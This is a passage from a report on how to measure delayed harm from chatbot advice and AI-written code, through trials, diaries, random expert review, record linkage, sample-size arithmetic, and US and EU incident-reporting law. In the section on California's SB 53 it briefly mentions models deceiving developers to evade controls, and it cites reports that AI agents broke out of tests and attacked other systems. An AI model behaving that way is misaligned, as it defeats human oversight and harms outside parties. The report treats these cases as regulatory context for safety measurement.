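The trial could not show what happens after people receive bad advice, because a second model screened every reply and replaced any that it judged harmful. The researchers later read the flagged replies and found that 22 participants, about 1%, would otherwise have received at least one potentially harmful message. If those 22 had followed it as often as people followed advice in general, about 17 would have acted on it, or roughly 700 in every 100,000 users. This estimate is crude because it treats every potentially harmful message as advice that someone could follow and omits any harmful replies that the screening model missed. That model's 96% accuracy came from a test without borderline replies.

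The hobby group also had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed a three-percentage-point difference in the share of people who got worse. Luettgau and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many participants they needed. They relied on people's own reports of following the advice, and some may have said they followed it to please the researchers. The questionnaires would not have picked up a missed legal deadline, and three weeks is much shorter than the three months it took the man who ate bromide to fall ill.

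The trial is therefore good evidence that people act on a chatbot's advice, but weak evidence about harm. In a longer trial, researchers could ask more specific questions. If a user had asked the chatbot about a sore leg, the researchers could ask her six months later whether and when she had seen a doctor, and what the doctor found. A clinician could then compare her answers with the conversation and spot an error she had missed.

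### Diaries

A user who answers a questionnaire months later may have forgotten what the chatbot told her. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, instead asked 25 patients in China to keep a diary for four weeks. The patients supplied links to their chatbot conversations or screenshots of them, and recorded any doctor visits and whether the chatbot's replies had affected their decisions. Of their 587 entries about consultations, 478 involved only chatbots, 80 both chatbots and doctors, and 29 only doctors.

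One patient wrote in her diary that a chatbot had told her normal bodily changes last only a day or two, while disease lasts more than three days and comes with abdominal pain. She decided that her symptoms were normal. If she had turned out to be ill, the diary would have held dated evidence of the advice and her decision. Another patient had a disease of the womb, and her doctor said she had to book surgery that day or lose the bed. She wanted to discuss it with the chatbot and her family first, but hospital records might show only that she had asked for time.

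Diaries make attribution much easier because patients record the advice before anyone knows the outcome. They also cover every chatbot a person uses. Twelve of the 25 patients used more than one chatbot, and three used eight.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. Cao and colleagues recruited 42 people, lost seven, and excluded ten whose entries were too short or irrelevant. The remaining 25 patients were mostly young women with degrees. They received $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one, which may have encouraged them to consult chatbots more often.

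Cao and colleagues chose not to correct the chatbots' answers during the study. This kept the patients' behaviour natural, but a researcher who follows such a rule may have to watch a patient act on dangerous advice. The UK researchers avoided that problem by filtering replies, but this removed much of the harm they might have studied. As a compromise, a clinician could read new entries every day, step in only when a patient is in danger, and record each intervention as a harm that would probably have happened.

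### Expert review of random conversations

Experts who read conversations can find errors that both users and checking programs miss, provided that they draw the conversations at random.

Suppose a provider has a million conversations about health, and a checking program flags 20,000 of them. Doctors read 400 flagged conversations and find errors in 120. They also read 400 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find errors in four.

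flagged: 20,000 × 120/400 = 6,000

unflagged: 980,000 × 4/400 = 9,800

If the doctors had read only the flagged conversations, they would have missed about 60% of the errors. The estimated number of errors in the unflagged conversations is uncertain, since four errors in a sample of 400 are compatible with about 2,700 to 25,000 in the whole group. The doctors would learn more from reading extra unflagged conversations than extra flagged ones.

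Reviewers should be independent of the provider, which might otherwise choose lenient ones, and should not know how the user fared. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a clot will easily spot the warning signs in her messages. Reviewers should also judge each conversation on their own before they compare notes. In the Swiss hospital study, Marx and colleagues had two doctors rate on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the hospital had missed a chance to make the diagnosis. A rating of 5 or more counted as an error, and senior doctors helped settle disagreements and ratings of 3 or 4.

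Personal advice is harder to judge than a diagnosis. Luettgau and colleagues hired licensed professionals to rate how harmful replies were, and the raters agreed poorly (kappa between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the subject). Reviewers of hospital records agree more. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review that found an average kappa of 0.65 across studies of one widely used method.

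The errors a study finds also depend on how it defines an error. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, counted a case only if there was clear evidence that someone could have acted differently. Under this rule, a chatbot that suggests a strained muscle to someone who mentions only a sore leg has made an error if it should have asked about swelling. A reviewer who checks only whether the reply fits the message might miss the error.

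Whatever definition they use, the reviewers cannot see what the user did next.

### Linking conversations to medical records

Hospitals have a similar problem with patients whom doctors wrongly reassure. The doctor may never hear from them again, and another hospital may treat the consequences. Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, describe a way to detect such errors in large sets of hospital or insurance records without reading each patient's file. The method looks for patients who received a harmless diagnosis at one visit and a dangerous one at another visit shortly afterward.

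The main example is dizziness and stroke. Dizziness usually comes from a harmless inner ear problem, but it can also signal a small stroke. After a small stroke, the risk of a major one is high for about 30 days and falls away by day 90. If emergency doctors sometimes mistake small strokes for ear trouble, major strokes should cluster in the weeks after those patients go home.

The look-back method starts with patients who have the disease. Researchers took about 190,000 patients admitted with a stroke and searched for earlier emergency visits after which they were sent home. Visits for dizziness judged harmless were unusually common in the two weeks before the stroke. Visits for back or abdominal pain, which doctors would not expect a stroke to cause, served as a check and were not unusually common.

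The look-forward method starts with the symptom. Researchers followed about 30,000 patients whose dizziness doctors had judged harmless before sending them home, and found more strokes than normal over the next 30 days. Heart attacks stayed at their usual rate, so the extra strokes were not simply due to worse health.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 30,000 patients have a stroke within 30 days, when 15 would be normal for people like them.

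60 − 15 = 45

Doctors probably missed strokes in about 45 of the 60 patients, but the records cannot show which ones. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* criticizes SPADE for this limitation, since it measures errors on average and is hard to apply to one person. A regulator could use the result, although it would not let an injured patient prove her case.

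Dhaliwal and Shojania (2018), in *The data of diagnostic error*, point out that SPADE works only for diseases that get worse quickly and are closely linked to one symptom. It also needs two separate visits, so it misses mistakes that a hospital makes and corrects during the same stay.

A chatbot version of the look-forward method could start with conversations in which the chatbot told users that a sore leg was probably a strain, and count how many of them went to hospital with a blood clot in the next 30 days. It would need several things that do not usually exist together:

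- a label for the advice in each conversation, including whether it depended on something the user still had to check
- a way to match users to their medical records, with their permission
- logs that the provider keeps for longer than the 30 days
- the normal rate of clots in similar people, and an unrelated illness, such as appendicitis, as a check

More clots than expected would show that the chatbot had reassured people who were ill. To estimate the excess harm, researchers would also need to compare how long people with sore legs took to get treatment after using the chatbot, searching the web or phoning a nurse.

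A look-back study would start in the hospital, where researchers would ask patients with blood clots for permission to search their chat histories for questions about leg pain. This could find a woman who asked a chatbot about her leg but told her doctor only that she thought she had pulled a muscle, even if she had forgotten the conversation. Researchers can similarly trace a security flaw back from its fix to the code change that introduced it, which is easier because Git records both changes.

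### What voluntary reports miss in hospitals

Record searches can also show how much harm a reporting system misses, as hospitals have found with trigger tools. A trigger is a clue in a patient's record, such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion, that suggests the patient may have been harmed. Reviewers look for triggers first and closely read only the records that contain one.

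Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, used the method at a Swedish hospital for four years. Each month they drew 20 records at random. Two nurses spent up to 20 minutes on each record, and a doctor joined them for the final decision on whether care had harmed the patient. In 960 records they found 271 adverse events, meaning injuries that medical care had caused or contributed to. Staff had entered only 17 of these (6.3%) in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

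Over the four years, the system received 24,834 reports of harm, incidents and near misses from a hospital with 128,100 comparable admissions. If the sample was typical, those admissions involved about 36,000 adverse events and the system recorded about 2,300 of them, so a system can receive many reports and still miss most of the harm.

Other reviews give similar figures. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a finding that voluntary reports catch about 4% of the events that trigger tools find. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* gives a range of 2% to 8%.

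US hospitals appear to do better, partly because investigators counted more than voluntary reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm to Medicare patients and asked hospitals whether they had recorded it in any reporting or surveillance system. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% of the 266 events their answers covered and gave unclear answers on another 16%. In 2012, HHS OIG had put the share missed at 86%.

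The reasons hospitals missed these events are relevant to chatbots. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of 94 recorded events to outside authorities and reported five.

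These organisations have trained staff, written records and a legal duty to look for harm. Chatbot users have none of these, so an even smaller share of the harm from chatbots probably reaches any database. Nobody has measured that share.

A provider could adapt the method by searching for later messages in which the same user mentions a hospital visit, a rejected claim or a doctor who disagreed, and having a person read the earlier conversation. Software could do the search, though *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that AI triggers flag many records in which nothing went wrong. It proposes further screening, such as checking whether the earlier symptom could plausibly be linked to the later disease.

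*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes that one method may miss harms that another finds, so researchers should use more than one. The overlap also helps them estimate the total. If a log search finds 100 harms, a hospital survey finds 50, and ten appear on both lists, the log search found ten of the survey's 50. This suggests that it catches about a fifth of all harms and that the total is about 500.

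100 ÷ (10/50) = 500

This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher than 500.

### Randomised access and staged release

A provider can give a new feature to a random half of its users and compare what happens to the two halves. The comparison can reveal a harm even if nobody recognises it as the AI's fault, because chance decided who got the feature. If hospital records show 40 more emergency admissions in one half than in the other, and that is more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference. A staged release works the same way if the provider chooses at random which regions get the feature first.

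If people in the second half use another company's chatbot instead, the trial measures the feature's effect only relative to its rivals. That may still be the right comparison for a provider deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one.

Harm can also change as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people took this into account. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented harm rates, all measured in the same month.

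| Group | People harmed |
|---|---|
| Has never had the AI | 1.0% |
| Gets the AI for the first time | 0.8% |
| Has used the AI regularly for a year | 1.3% |
| Used it for a year and has just lost it | 1.2% |

The immediate effect is the difference between first use and no use (0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 points). The habituation effect is the difference between regular use and first use (1.3 − 0.8 = +0.5), and the global effect is the sum of the two (+0.3). The skilling effect is the difference between people who have lost the AI and people who never had it (1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2). In this example, new users check the AI's answers carefully and benefit, while regular users have stopped checking. Researchers who ran a single-session trial would conclude that the AI reduces harm.

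Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects with a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. They assume that the AI stays the same throughout, which is rarely true of a commercial chatbot. Their design also needs people who have never used the AI. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI had no such group, so it could not show whether the users who stopped were still worse off than if they had never started.

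### Planted errors

Researchers can measure how often users notice errors by planting known errors in the work. For example, they could give each of 200 office workers a merged spreadsheet with one price changed. If 60 notice, the recognition rate is about 30%. If the same workers found 30 genuine AI errors in similar spreadsheets, the researchers could estimate that there were about 100 in total.

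30 ÷ 0.3 = 100

This estimate assumes that workers notice planted errors as often as real ones. If they notice real errors only half as often, there were 200 real errors. Researchers should plant mistakes that AI systems have actually made in similar work instead of inventing obvious ones. In the studies of medical answers described earlier, people did worse with errors a model had made on its own than with errors it had written on request.

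People also look harder for errors when they know that somebody is testing them. Researchers can ask for consent to a study of "office work with AI" and explain the errors afterwards. An ethics committee may accept this for a spreadsheet, but researchers could not do it with a real patient's medicines. To study medical advice, they would have to use invented patients, as the Oxford researchers did, though participants then have less at stake. Researchers must also correct each planted error before anyone acts on it, so the method can measure whether people notice an error while using the AI, but not whether they recognize it after something goes wrong.

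### How many people a study needs

Serious harm is rare, so a study has to be large to detect it. Suppose a chatbot doubles the rate of some injury from 0.1% to 0.2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

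where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. For this example,

n = 7.85 × (0.001996 + 0.000999) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The study would need about 47,000 people in total, and its conclusion would rest on about 70 injuries, 47 in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. Detecting a smaller difference between the groups would require far more people.

| Rate without the AI | Rate with the AI | People needed in each group |
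|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1,650,000 |

The last row matters for staged releases. If a provider gives everyone in a region a new health feature but only a tenth of them use it, doubling the risk for those users raises the region's rate from 0.1% to just 0.11%. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could run a study of that size, but few universities could.

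A study that finds no harm at all also proves less than it may seem to. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 people would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

If a study finds no harms among 3,000 people, a rate above about 0.1% is unlikely, but a lower rate is still possible. Among 40 million users, 0.1% would be 40,000 people. For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of people. No participant in the UK trial reported harmful or distressing content, but with 2,302 participants the limit is about 0.13%, assuming all of them would have recognised such content. If only half would have, the limit doubles.

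Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by studying those at higher risk, such as people who ask about chest pain, or by measuring something more common than injury, such as a delay in seeing a doctor, though a delay does not always lead to harm. The look-back method largely avoids the need for large numbers because it starts with people who are already ill.

### Dropout, privacy and changing models

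When harm is rare, even a little dropout can hide it. In the study with 23,500 people per group, 47 chatbot users are injured. Suppose that 95% of users answer the final questionnaire, as in the UK trial, but only half of the injured do, because the others are in hospital or too angry to reply. The researchers count 23 or 24 injuries, the same as in the other group, and conclude that the chatbot is safe. Medical records would show the missing cases, so a large study should ask at the start for permission to check them.

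People who let researchers link their chatbot conversations to their medical records may differ from those who refuse. Someone who has asked a chatbot about an abortion or an addiction has good reason to refuse, and the combined file would be more sensitive than either part alone. An independent body could do the matching instead. The chatbot provider would send it the date and type of advice, the hospital would send the date and diagnosis, and neither would see the other's data. The body would publish only totals. This would protect users, but reviewers could not read a suspicious conversation unless the user had separately agreed to that.

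Taking part in a study can also change what people do. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, as an ethical study should, so people may follow advice more readily without that warning.

Because providers and users delete old conversations, a study that starts from hospital admissions may have none to search. A study that enrols people in advance can copy each conversation when it takes place, but it will miss patients who had not joined before they fell ill.

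Commercial models may change several times during a study. If a provider replaced its model three times in a year, the 23,500 people with the chatbot would be spread over four versions, about 5,900 on each. A comparison of one version with an equally large control group could reliably detect a rise from 0.1% only if it reached about 0.34%. Researchers can pool the versions to measure the average harm over the year, as long as they record which version gave each answer, but they could miss one bad version among three good ones. The provider could instead keep the original model running for everyone in the study, but if it found a dangerous fault, it would have to correct it and lose the comparison.

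## How a harm discovered late can enter a failure count

In the earlier example, an AI agent added an insecure customer lookup to a shop's website in March 2025, and a programmer repaired it in June 2026. Anyone adding this flaw to a failure count has to decide whether to count it in 2025 or 2026 and which model to count it against. If no attacker ever used the flaw, they also have to decide whether to count it at all.

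### What an entry needs

The last decision depends on what the count measures. A count of failures would include the flaw as soon as someone found it, but a count of harms would include it only if someone had lost money or data. The man who poisoned himself with bromide spent three weeks in hospital, so he would count as harmed under almost any definition.

An entry also needs a link to an AI output and, ideally, to the model version that produced it. The shop's Git history may show which tool was used but seldom which version. The man's doctors never saw his conversation and had to infer the version. Requiring proof would exclude his case, but accepting every claim would fill the count with guesses. Drug-safety authorities handle the same problem by grading each report of a suspected side effect on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely". On a similar scale for AI, the bromide case would fall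 somewhere in the middle, because the doctors got a comparable answer when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 the question.

A harm discovered late can be counted under the date of the output or the date of discovery, and the choice can reverse a trend. Suppose a provider has recorded the following harms (all numbers are invented).

| Year of the AI output | Found in 2024 | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Total so far |
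|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 2025 | – | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 2026 | – | – | 40 | 40 |

The last column suggests that harm fell by almost half in 2026. But people have had only one year to discover the harms from 2026 and three years to discover those from 2024. Harms from 2024 outputs tripled from 20 in the first year to 60 by the third. If later harms surface at the same pace, the final totals will be

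2025: 75 × 60/50 = 90

2026: 40 × 60/20 = 120

Harm is therefore rising, from 60 to 90 to 120. Insurers use this method to estimate claims that customers have not made yet. It assumes that the delays stay the same and that no more cases from 2024 turn up. If better scanners helped people find flaws sooner, the projection for 2026 would be too high.

A count by date of discovery would give 20, 60 and 95 for the three years. These totals never need correcting, but the 95 harms found in 2026 come from three years of outputs, and the provider may have withdrawn some of the models that produced them. Recording both the output date and the discovery date in each entry allows either count.

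A count by date of output needs a rule for revising old totals. The provider in the example would have reported 20 harms for 2024 at first, then 50, then 60. It could recalculate every year, keep the earlier totals visible and give a reason for each change. Some revisions would be downward. If OpenAI found the bromide conversation and it contained a clear warning against eating the substance, the entry would need a lower grade or might have to be removed.

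### Databases built on news

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone, usually with a link to a published article. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories about AI incidents. Either could include the bromide case because the doctors published it and journalists then wrote about it. If the doctors had treated the man without publishing the case, neither would have had anything to collect.

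The shop's flaw would probably never reach them. Newspapers seldom cover small shops' databases, and a story about stolen customer details would be unlikely to mention who or what wrote the code.

In the United States, journalists do much of the counting of chatbot harms. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, notes that The New York Times documented over 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. It also lists independent incident reporting among the things commercial chatbots lack.

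### Reports to the US device regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system much better suited to late discoveries. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after learning that its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The form has separate spaces for the date of the event and the date of the report, and a space for the device's model. If the manufacturer later learns something the form should have included, it has to send a supplement.

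However, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's terms rule out both uses, so the company probably would not have had to report the bromide case to the FDA. The patient or his doctors could have reported it voluntarily. The shop's website is plainly not a medical device.

Even for medical devices, the FDA warns that the reports it receives cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs, because many events go unreported and a report does not prove that the device was at fault.

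### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act has the widest legal definition of the four. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The word "indirectly" matters for latent harm, since the man with bromism made several decisions of his own between reading the answer and falling ill. The European Commission's draft guidance also interprets "malfunction" broadly, with examples that include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

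The duty to report is much narrower than the definition. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. High-risk systems include those that help select job applicants and those that form part of certain medical devices, but a general chatbot or coding assistant does not usually qualify.

The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

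A separate duty already covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has published a reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If a European fell ill in the same way after using a current version of ChatGPT, OpenAI might well have to report it, but only after learning of the case and accepting that ChatGPT had contributed.

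A theft of the shop's customer list might also meet the definition, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the AI provider would first have to hear about it. The shop would normally have to report the theft to a data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, but would not have to say that an AI wrote the code.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" and define them in nearly the same words. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

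- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk"
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

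The bromide case meets none of these conditions. ChatGPT answered a question, one person fell ill, and nobody lost control of anything. The shop's flaw doesn't meet them either, and probably wouldn't even if thieves used identical flaws in thousands of shops to steal more than $1 billion, because the thieves would be human and writing insecure code is not on the list of three.

California may widen its law. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that the governor asked in September for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies' systems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November, recommends broader reporting. Legislators can propose bills starting 7 December. Because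 the agents' attacks prompted the change, a wider definition would probably still exclude one patient's poisoning.

Anyone may report an incident through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state's emergency office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office will publish anonymised annual totals from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028, so outsiders may not be able to tell which model an incident involved.

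The table shows how the two cases would fare. For the shop, it assumes that a thief has copied the customer list.

| Count | Bromide case | Insecure code in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Yes, once published | Only if the theft makes the news and somebody mentions AI |
| FDA device reports | Voluntary report possible | No |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, if it happened in Europe and the provider knew | Possibly, if the provider knew |
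| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No |

### Deadlines that start at discovery

Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. The law does not define that word, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies to define it themselves. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers only 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion.

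California's advisers also want to cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That could matter a lot while an AI agent is attacking other computers, but it would shorten the total delay by about 3% for a flaw that stays hidden for 15 months.

Both states let developers amend a report when they learn more, but neither requires it. Such a requirement would matter most for harms that develop slowly. New York's new oversight office could fill this gap, because it may require further information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

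### Missing logs and missing codes

By the time somebody recognises a harm, the provider may have deleted the conversation. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the man with bromism, who fell ill after three months. But if security flaws take an average of four years to find, as in the open-source projects described earlier, only about 12% are found within six months. Git can supply some of the missing evidence for code, but nothing similar exists for medical or legal advice.

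SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years. It sets no such period for conversations, and there are good reasons not to keep everyone's private chats that long.

A provider could instead keep a fingerprint of each conversation, a short code computed from the text that changes if anybody alters a single character. The provider would store the code with the date and model version, and delete the text. If a user later produced her own copy, the provider could compute its code and confirm that the copy was genuine. This would help only users who had saved their conversations exactly. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so a rating can also preserve evidence, though few users would think of rating a chat for that reason.

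Hospitals record illnesses and injuries with standard codes, which cover many external causes, from falls to traffic accidents, but not reliance on a chatbot. To find such cases, researchers have to search doctors' free-text notes, which may not mention the chatbot. A new code would help only if staff used it, which would require asking patients where they had looked for advice before coming in. Court records classify a claim by its subject, not by where the claimant got advice. Public records of software vulnerabilities describe the type of flaw and the affected versions, but do not normally show whether an AI wrote the faulty line.

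### Why a provider might not look

*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in California risks a penalty of up to $1 million. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But a company that never searches for latent harm will rarely know of any to report. If it does search, it may start a legal deadline, create evidence for lawsuits and make its product look worse than a rival's. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing removes only part of this deterrent to searching.

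A regulator could address this directly by requiring each large provider to have independent experts review a random sample of conversations every quarter, and by penalising providers for skipping the review rather than for what it finds. Harsher penalties for late reports would do little and might discourage companies from looking.

The reviewers would need protection from commercial pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's advisers suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies. Their suggestion concerns safety tests of powerful models, but the same arrangement would suit a review of ordinary conversations.

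### A count in two parts

Suppose a provider handles 50 million conversations in a quarter and receives 40 reports of serious trouble. Reviewers also read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find six serious errors.

6 ÷ 10,000 × 50,000,000 = 30,000

Six is a small number, and another sample might have contained three or ten. If samples of this size contained 2.2 errors on average, reviewers would find six or more only 2.5% of the time. If they contained 13.1 on average, reviewers would find six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Each error in the sample represents 5,000 in the whole, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 11,000 to about 65,000.

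It is tempting to divide 40 by 30,000 and conclude that users report one serious error in 750. But the two numbers measure different things. The 30,000 are errors, including those that users ignored, corrected or followed without injury. The 40 are reports, some of which may be duplicates or concern trouble that the chatbot did not cause. To estimate harms, the provider needs one more share:

harms = serious errors × share of serious errors that led to harm

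Measuring that share requires following up with the people who received the errors to find out whether they acted on them and what happened. Six people are far too few, because even if none of them had come to harm, the true share could be as high as 39%, or nearly 12,000 harms.

Suppose the reviewers collect 200 serious errors and follow up with all the users. At six errors per 10,000 conversations, they would have to read about 333,000 conversations, unless a checking program helped pick out likely errors. If the errors harmed 10 of the 200 users, the share is 5% and the estimate is 1,500 harms.

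That share is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2.4% to 9%. Combining the low ends of both intervals, and then the high ends, gives a range of about 270 to 5,900 harms. This range is somewhat wider than necessary, because both estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Some of these people might have come to harm even without the chatbot. If 2% of similar people came to harm after a web search, the excess share would be 3%, or about 900 harms.

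The provider could then publish the following.

| Item, for one quarter | Figure |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 million |
| Reports received | 40 |
| Reports confirmed and traced to an output | 12 |
| Serious errors found in 10,000 random conversations | 6 |
| Estimated serious errors | 30,000 (11,000 to 65,000) |
| Estimated harms | 1,500 (270 to 5,900) |

Unlike the first division, dividing 12 by 1,500 compares one count of harms with another. The result suggests that the provider has confirmed about 0.8% of the harms, with a range from 0.2% to more than 4%.

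### Objections to publishing estimates

The estimate of 30,000 may look far more exact than six errors can justify. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for disagreement over what counts as serious, and the professionals who rated personal advice in the UK trial agreed poorly. If a stricter panel had found nine errors in the same conversations, the estimate would have been 45,000. The provider should therefore publish the six, the 10,000 and the definition of a serious error alongside the estimate, so that others can redo the calculation. It should still include the estimate, because without it readers would take the 12 confirmed harms as the total.

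Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Reviewers would read thousands of conversations about illness, debt and marriage, and removing names does not always hide who wrote them. The provider could ask users for permission, though refusals would distort the sample. If a fifth of users refused and their conversations contained serious errors twice as often, the true total would be 36,000 instead of the estimated 30,000. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty from finding only six errors. Asking for consent therefore seems workable, unless the people who refuse are very different from the rest.

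The cost per conversation depends on the size of the provider. If an expert spends five minutes on each conversation, reviewing a sample of 10,000 takes about 830 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $125,000, or a quarter of a cent for each of the 50 million conversations. A small company with a million conversations would need nearly the same sample for the same precision, so it would pay about 12 cents per conversation. A rule could exempt small providers or let them share a panel. The follow-up would cost much more, but a provider could repeat it every year or two instead of every quarter.

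Competition is the main reason not to rely on companies to publish these estimates voluntarily. A company that published 30,000 estimated errors next to a rival's 40 reports would look 750 times worse, even if its model was better. The estimates would be comparable only if all large providers had to publish them, using the same definition and preferably the same reviewers.

### Telling users about an error found later

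Reviewers who find a dangerous answer may be able to prevent the harm by warning the user. A warning could have stopped the man with bromism at any time during three months, and the tenant with the wrong deadline could have been warned during 19 days. Car makers write to owners when they discover a dangerous fault, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives users a right to a similar warning. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, but the law does not mention the person who received the answer.

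A provider should usually tell the user when reviewers are sure of the error, the possible harm is serious and there is still time to avoid it. Even then, a relative who shares the user's email account could see a message about an HIV test or a divorce, so the notice should only ask the user to log in. Notifying users also reveals that somebody has read their conversation, which they should already know from the consent form.

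Warning the six users in the sample would leave about 30,000 others uninformed. The provider could look for them by running a checking program on all 50 million conversations. If the program caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations, it would produce 24,000 correct warnings and about 500,000 false ones. Only about one warning in 22 would be right, and some people who received a false warning might stop taking a medicine they needed.

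A narrower search would work better. If a pharmacist discovers that the chatbot wrongly describes two medicines as safe together, the provider can search its logs for that pair and have people check the matches. It could also search for a passage of code known to be insecure and alert the account holders who received it. The provider does not know who the shop's customers are, so the shop would have to warn them itself.

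The provider can also use a warning to ask users whether they have already acted on the answer and what happened, which would supply some of the follow-up data that the two-part count needs. But warnings prevent harm, so the share of users who come to harm will be lower among warned users than among unwarned ones. To correct for this, the provider would have to record how many people changed their plans because of the warning and estimate how many of them would otherwise have come to harm.
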